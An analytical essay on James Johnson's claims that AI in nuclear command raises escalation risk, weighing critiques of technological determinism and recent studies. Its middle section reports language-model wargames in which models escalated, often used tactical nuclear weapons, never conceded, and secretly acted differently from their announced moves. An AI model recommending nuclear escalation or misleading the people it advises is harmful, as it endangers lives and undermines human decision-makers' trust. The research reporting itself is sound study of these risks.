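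Johnson admits that the method relies on hypotheses that nobody can falsify. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), he also calls his arguments "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation. Yet he concludes that the 2024 article "finds support" for the brinkmanship model. That goes too far, because a few coherent paths to disaster can exist even if the risk is negligible, as the red-line model holds. Two stories that Johnson wrote to end in nuclear use therefore cannot show which model is right. He also cites a 2022 wargame about Taiwan, run by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which the two sides unknowingly crossed each other's red lines. This is better evidence because the players made their own choices.

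Arms Control Today calls Johnson's book the most important about preventing nuclear war in recent years, and Modern Diplomacy's *AI and the Bomb* (2024) calls it "extremely perceptive". The Arms Control Today review accepts the flash war story rather easily. It says the story "underscores the fact" that AI outside nuclear command may combine with other systems in unforeseen ways, but the story only illustrates that possibility and is not evidence for it.

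### Crises played by language models

Researchers can now use language models to simulate a crisis without scripting its outcome. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues ran a US-China wargame without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

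*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed simulation so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced its intended action, and then secretly chose an action that could be quite different from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an "accident" that escalated them by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

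Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on or near a battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

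Payne's result on time pressure is the closest to Johnson's argument. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. Facing defeat at a deadline is also different from having six minutes to interpret a warning. The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

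Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country that the model was advising. They ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

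The two studies' results differ less than they appear to, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the rules or model versions, or from rivalry that builds up during a long game and that a single question cannot capture.

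No human leader took part in either study, so they provide limited evidence about Johnson's argument. In Payne's games, as in the flash war, two AI systems react to each other, but the systems in Johnson's story have to persuade people before anything happens. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. To test Johnson's claim, researchers would have to put officials through the same crisis with and without AI advice. Jensen and colleagues leave the study of people working with these models to future research.

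Their results on consistency apply more directly to an adviser. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option, by up to 8.3 percentage points. A president with six minutes would probably see one answer to one version of the question, and would have no way of knowing that the same software might have given a different one.

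## The charge of technological determinism and Johnson's replies

Technological determinism combines two claims. One is that a technology spreads by its own logic, so governments will end up with it whatever they decide. The other is that a technology's features fix its effects, whoever owns it. A person can hold one without the other. For example, someone could think that every army will end up using AI but that the results will depend on which army it is.

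Critics mostly make this charge against the whole literature on new weapons and nuclear stability. Talmadge's version came out in 2019, before Johnson's article on delegation. Kroenig's 2021 article does not cite Johnson, although Johnson's 2024 article cites Kroenig. Hunter and Bowen cite Johnson, but their complaint is about what AI can do. The review in Arms Control Today does not raise determinism. No published exchange about determinism between Johnson and a critic has been found, so the "replies" here are passages Johnson wrote for other purposes.

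### Whether AI is bound to arrive

In the 2020 article, Johnson suggests that the question is less whether AI will enter NC3 than "by whom, to what extent, and at what cost". This line closes a passage about why some states will be keener than others to adopt AI, though read alone it takes adoption for granted. Johnson expects elections, launch procedures and settled relations between politicians and generals to make democracies more reluctant. He assumes that some states will adopt AI and that politics will determine how much.

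Johnson himself uses the critics' word in his 2022 article on military decision-making, where he writes of "geostrategic and technological deterministic forces" that push armed forces towards AI. The sentence is mainly about how much commanders' intuition will still matter, but Johnson also says in it that armed forces want to gain a first-mover advantage and feel less vulnerable. If each state adopts AI because it fears that its rivals will, adoption may be close to unavoidable for any one of them, but "deterministic" is an unfortunate word for this because the cause is rivalry.

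Johnson's strongest wording is in an essay for the European Leadership Network, written more than a year into the war in Ukraine. He calls the drive to combine AI with military capabilities "irreversible and exponential", referring to armed forces in general, not nuclear command. In the next sentence, he describes the effects on people in war as "neither incontrovertible nor pre-determined". He therefore comes close to the first determinist claim but rejects the second. He then recommends limiting how much authority AI systems have, which assumes that people can choose.

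The best-known passage against the charge of determinism is a weaker defense than it looks. In 2020 Johnson wrote that it is "not an immutable fact (or trajectory)" that military systems will contain AI, and that human policymakers will decide. However, that sentence is about AI that is "nascent" and prone to errors and accidents, and Johnson describes the policymakers' task as weighing the trade-offs "and ultimately, implementing these innovations" in nuclear command. The passage still seems to assume that AI will eventually be installed, and mostly leaves open how mature it will be by then.

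Johnson's proposals are better evidence that he believes in choice. He suggests that the great powers might agree to ban AI from authorising nuclear launches, and to ban malicious software aimed at each other's nuclear command. He cites a 1968 NATO conference on the risks of software and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as precedents for dealing with a dangerous technology. He doubts that anyone could verify such bans, and he thinks Washington and Beijing are very unlikely to accept limits on technology that targets each other's command systems. But distrust between governments is a political obstacle rather than a technological one.

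Johnson treats the spread of AI through armed forces as nearly certain, but plenty of people who are not determinists make the same forecast. The Arms Control Association also thinks AI is likely to enter NC3 over the next decade, "given the current trajectory". Arms Control Today reports that in 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, called it "inevitable" that AI would be used for things that "touch nuclear weapons". Such a forecast can come true because of budgets, rivalry or convenience. It is determinist only if the forecaster thinks the technology itself leaves governments no alternative, and Johnson does not argue that.

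### Necessary but rarely sufficient

The second claim matters more, because Johnson's thesis is about effects. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, Talmadge (2019) asked whether new technologies make a war more likely to escalate once it has begun. Her three Cold War cases gave little support to the idea that technology is an "independent, primary driver of otherwise avoidable escalation". She concluded that technology is more often an intervening variable, a link between a cause and its result, and is "sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient" for escalation.

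One of the cases is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy strongly influenced by the idea of massive retaliation. According to a 2019 South Asian Voices review of Talmadge's article, NATO adopted it while the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary. As the technology improved, policymakers became more cautious about escalation, which is the opposite of what one would expect if weapons drove policy.

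The review applies the same reasoning to India and Pakistan. In 1999, soon after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil sector of Kashmir. It used an old plan to pursue political aims that predated its bomb, so the reviewer concludes that the new weapons did not cause the conflict. This conclusion is hasty, because Pakistan may have dared to use the plan only once it had nuclear weapons to deter a full Indian response. The other example, from 2019, is better. India carried out airstrikes inside Pakistan without the advanced Rafale fighter, whose absence its prime minister later lamented.

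The reviewer also doubts that lessons from the Cold War fully carry over. India and Pakistan share a contested border, distrust each other deeply and are unequal in power. New Indian air defences and a missile submarine could convince Pakistan that India could strike first and then weaken the retaliation. A modest improvement in technology might be more likely to start an escalation there than it would have been between Washington and Moscow.

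Talmadge's finding is compatible with Johnson's thesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that political disputes produce 100 crises between nuclear powers over a long period. Without AI, each has a 1% chance of turning nuclear, and with AI, a 2% chance. The expected number of nuclear wars is then

100 × 0.01 = 1 without AI, and 100 × 0.02 = 2 with it.

Politics caused every crisis in this example, and AI was not sufficient to cause a nuclear war, since about 98 of the 100 crises ended without nuclear use. Yet AI doubled the expected number of nuclear wars. Johnson's argument only requires that AI raise the probability that a crisis leads to nuclear use. Talmadge's finding would contradict Johnson if he claimed that AI could cause a nuclear war without a political conflict behind it, but even Johnson's story of the false leak about missile launchers begins with two states already in a crisis.

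In the same example, halving the number of crises would prevent as many wars as removing AI would, so it makes little difference which factor one calls the real cause.

MC 48 is also better evidence about deliberate threats than about mistakes. According to the review, Talmadge gives technology a larger role in inadvertent escalation, especially when it makes leaders think there is an advantage in going first. Johnson's argument is similar. The introduction to Johnson's 2022 article lists Talmadge's paper among recent work on AI and other emerging technologies, but does not discuss her finding.

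### Bakers and arsonists

Kroenig (2021) makes the charge most bluntly in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* He complains that scholars treat states as "black boxes" with nuclear weapons, each facing a mirror image of itself, and rarely name particular countries. He compares states to bakers and arsonists, who both use fire but for very different purposes. The United States and its allies benefit from the present international order, so he expects new weapons in their hands to reinforce it. Russia and China want to change that order. A new military advantage might tempt them to attack a neighbour, the United States might come to its defence, and the war might turn nuclear. Kroenig notes that, in one dataset, the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents.

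He therefore recommends that democracies keep their technological lead and deny new military technology to Russia and China. If the technology itself were the problem, he writes, no state should have it.

Technology still plays a large part in this argument. Russia and China already have their ambitions, but new weapons make them think they could win. Kroenig thinks any technology that shifts the local balance of power in Eastern Europe or the Indo-Pacific could threaten nuclear stability, whether or not it affects nuclear forces directly. He also finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" the United States or its allies using a new advantage to attack Russia or China. But in a crisis it matters whether Beijing can imagine such an attack, and Johnson's AI-security dilemma is about that kind of fear.

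The complaint about treating states as black boxes mostly does not apply to Johnson, who often names countries and compares their regimes and doctrines. It does apply to one passage in the 2020 article, where the false leak about missile launchers involves only "State A" and "State B". His Taiwan stories almost illustrate Kroenig's argument. In the version for the European Leadership Network, the war begins because an ailing Xi Jinping wants to secure his legacy by taking the island.

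Kroenig also attacks "use it or lose it", the idea that a leader who expects to lose the nuclear arsenal will fire it first. He calls this a false dilemma, because leaders have many other options in a crisis and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest and most damaging of them. This criticism does apply to Johnson. In the 2020 article, Johnson writes that leaders with poor warning systems could feel intense pressure to strike first because of "perceived use-them-or-lose-them imperatives", and his 2021 account of a war between the United States and China relies on similar reasoning. The word "perceived" weakens the criticism a little, since people do act on false dilemmas they believe in.

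There is also some evidence from experiments and wargames that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". This is Jacquelyn Schneider's conclusion in a book chapter, as quoted in a book note from PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute. It weakens Johnson's "use it or lose it" argument but supports his 2020 warning that trust in AI predictions could embolden a state to do something provocative that it would otherwise have thought too risky. If Schneider is right, Johnson should give that mechanism more weight.

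Kroenig lists escalation by misperception separately, as the case in which leaders wrongly believe that a nuclear attack has begun or is about to begin, but his reply about false dilemmas addresses leaders who knowingly start a nuclear war. A president who believes that missiles are already in the air thinks the other side has started the war, so the usual reluctance to go first no longer restrains a launch. Part of Kroenig's point still holds, because a state with submarines at sea can wait for proof. That point applies much less to a state with few weapons that would survive an attack.

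Kroenig disputes the idea of strategic stability too. Many strategists think that rough equality between nuclear powers keeps the peace, but he argues that it leaves both sides unsure who would win, and that obvious superiority may be safer. If so, a clear American lead in AI might be stabilising. But such a lead may not be obvious, because software is hard to judge from outside, and Kroenig himself says that new technology can increase uncertainty about the balance of power.

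### What Johnson says AI depends on

Near the start of the 2020 article, Johnson asks how regime type, doctrine, strategic culture and the make-up of a state's forces might affect its willingness to develop AI for nuclear use. He also expects the effects to vary. He writes that American defence planners worry more than Chinese ones that a small conventional conflict could escalate to the strategic level, but worry less about controlling a war once it has turned nuclear.

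This answers the accusation that he ignores politics, but is less successful as an explanation. In a footnote, Johnson says that autocrats who fear for their survival might assume the worst about a rival, but that leaders of closed systems such as China might instead be overconfident. Both are plausible, but he gives no way to tell which to expect, so regime type could explain almost any outcome.

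His other answer is that AI speeds up something that was already happening. The article first notes that computers had been shortening decision times since the Cold War, and later says that AI is "likely to accelerate this trend". Similarly, Johnson wrote in 2023 that AI-powered technology had "amplified and radicalized" Russia's nuclear rhetoric. On this view, AI strengthens a threat that the Kremlin had its own reasons to make. But a determinist could also believe that AI accelerates existing trends, because the fact that a trend began before AI does not show that anyone can slow it down.

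Johnson's claim in the 2020 abstract is more conditional in the published version than in the accepted manuscript. In the manuscript, he writes that AI decision-support tools, by taking over the role of human judgement, "will be fundamentally destabilizing". A sentence fragment follows, beginning "In particular, if defense planners come to view" the tools as a cure for human weaknesses, so the "if" only introduces an especially bad case. In the published abstract the two are a single sentence, and the whole claim is conditional on planners coming to see the tools that way.

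An editor may have made the change only to fix a sentence fragment. But the manuscript's abstract can be read to mean that the software is dangerous in itself, while in the published abstract the danger depends on what planners believe about the software. The published wording fits the body of the article much better, and it is the fairer version to criticise.

Johnson's later language sometimes sounds deterministic again. In his essay for the European Leadership Network, he writes that AI "is not a passive or neutral actor" and will become a "de facto strategic actor" in war if people automate the cycle of decisions. These statements assign agency to a technology, though people must first choose to automate. Readers can also make him sound more deterministic than he is. Stratheia's *Book Review* describes the flash war in *AI and the Bomb* as the result of trusting AI to make "fully autonomous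 decisions" about a nuclear exchange. But in the minute-by-minute version of the story that Johnson published in 2022, leaders approve the strikes.

### Who builds the weapons, and why

A third kind of criticism comes from the study of how societies produce technology. *Products of patrons and producers* argues that analysts often treat new weapons as if they had "immutable technological characteristics and predetermined strategic effects". It proposes examining the technical features that shape a weapon's development, the strategic reasons for using it, and the social forces that affect how people see, build and deploy it. Its test case is hypersonic weapons, whose development was long and indirect because of technical limits, competing purposes and the organisations involved. Their effects on deterrence depended on context.

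The article's framework also applies to technologies other than hypersonic weapons, and applying it to Johnson exposes a gap in his work. He writes a good deal about strategy and perception, but much less about how a research project becomes something an officer uses. For example, the 2020 article describes RAID, a program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that predicts an enemy's movements up to five hours ahead. In early tests between 2004 and 2008, it was faster and more accurate than human planners. Johnson then discusses future versions that might predict where a war will break out and map out an entire campaign. He does not ask whether any army adopted RAID, or what had become of it in the twelve years since those tests.

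Johnson does describe some of the pressures on buyers. Besides the rush to keep up with rivals, he mentions in the European Leadership Network essay that leaders may be more inclined to use a weapon because they have already spent time and money on it. These pressures are social, but they all push towards more AI. Armies also cancel projects, run out of money and distrust new equipment. An account that leaves this out tends to make adoption look more certain than it is.

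Harrington and Englert, who write about states without nuclear weapons, take a position between the two extremes. They argue that technology affects human agency "by altering the range of possible action", and reject theories that treat people as merely working out the best response to a technology. Most of what Johnson writes about AI fits their description. For example, software that finds mobile missile launchers makes a new kind of attack possible, but a government still has to order the attack.

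### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 few people in this debate argued that either technology or politics explained everything. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) compares AI to electricity because it works through many other systems, and expects no uniform effect on deterrence. Speed and autonomy could make a threat more believable, but they could also make it harder to reassure an opponent that complying will stop the attack. Lonergan does not mention Johnson in this essay, but reviewed his *AI and the Bomb* with Shawn Lonergan the same year.

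A roundtable in the Texas National Security Review takes a similar approach, but its contributors are more worried. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) introduce it in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where they examine how the features of new technologies "interact with human choices and biases". They describe the contributors as "collectively pessimistic" about the short to medium term. They cite Kroenig as a sceptic in one note and Johnson's 2020 article in another note on automation bias, without contrasting the two.

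Trinkunas and Lin also describe how new technology might help. Defenders could keep their mobile missiles hidden by fooling surveillance systems, much as protesters in Hong Kong used lasers against cameras in 2019. Precise conventional weapons could give leaders an alternative to nuclear ones. And a country without nuclear weapons might be able to inflict heavy losses on a country that has them, as Ukraine has done to Russia.

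The evidence from Ukraine gives Johnson's argument mixed support. The new weapons used in that war have not so far led to nuclear escalation. But *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident, a danger that Schneider and Johnson both warn about. Russia had its own political reasons to invade, and its belief in its weapons may have made the invasion look easier.

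Some recent commentary argues against a position that Johnson does not hold. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticizes researchers for fixating on AI launching nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI mainly affects how people think about escalation and risk. Johnson's 2020 article had already identified people's reliance on AI advice as the danger.

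In the roundtable's most practical objection to determinism, Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could give up its land-based missiles and rely on submarines and aircraft. That would largely remove the six-minute deadline without changing any software.
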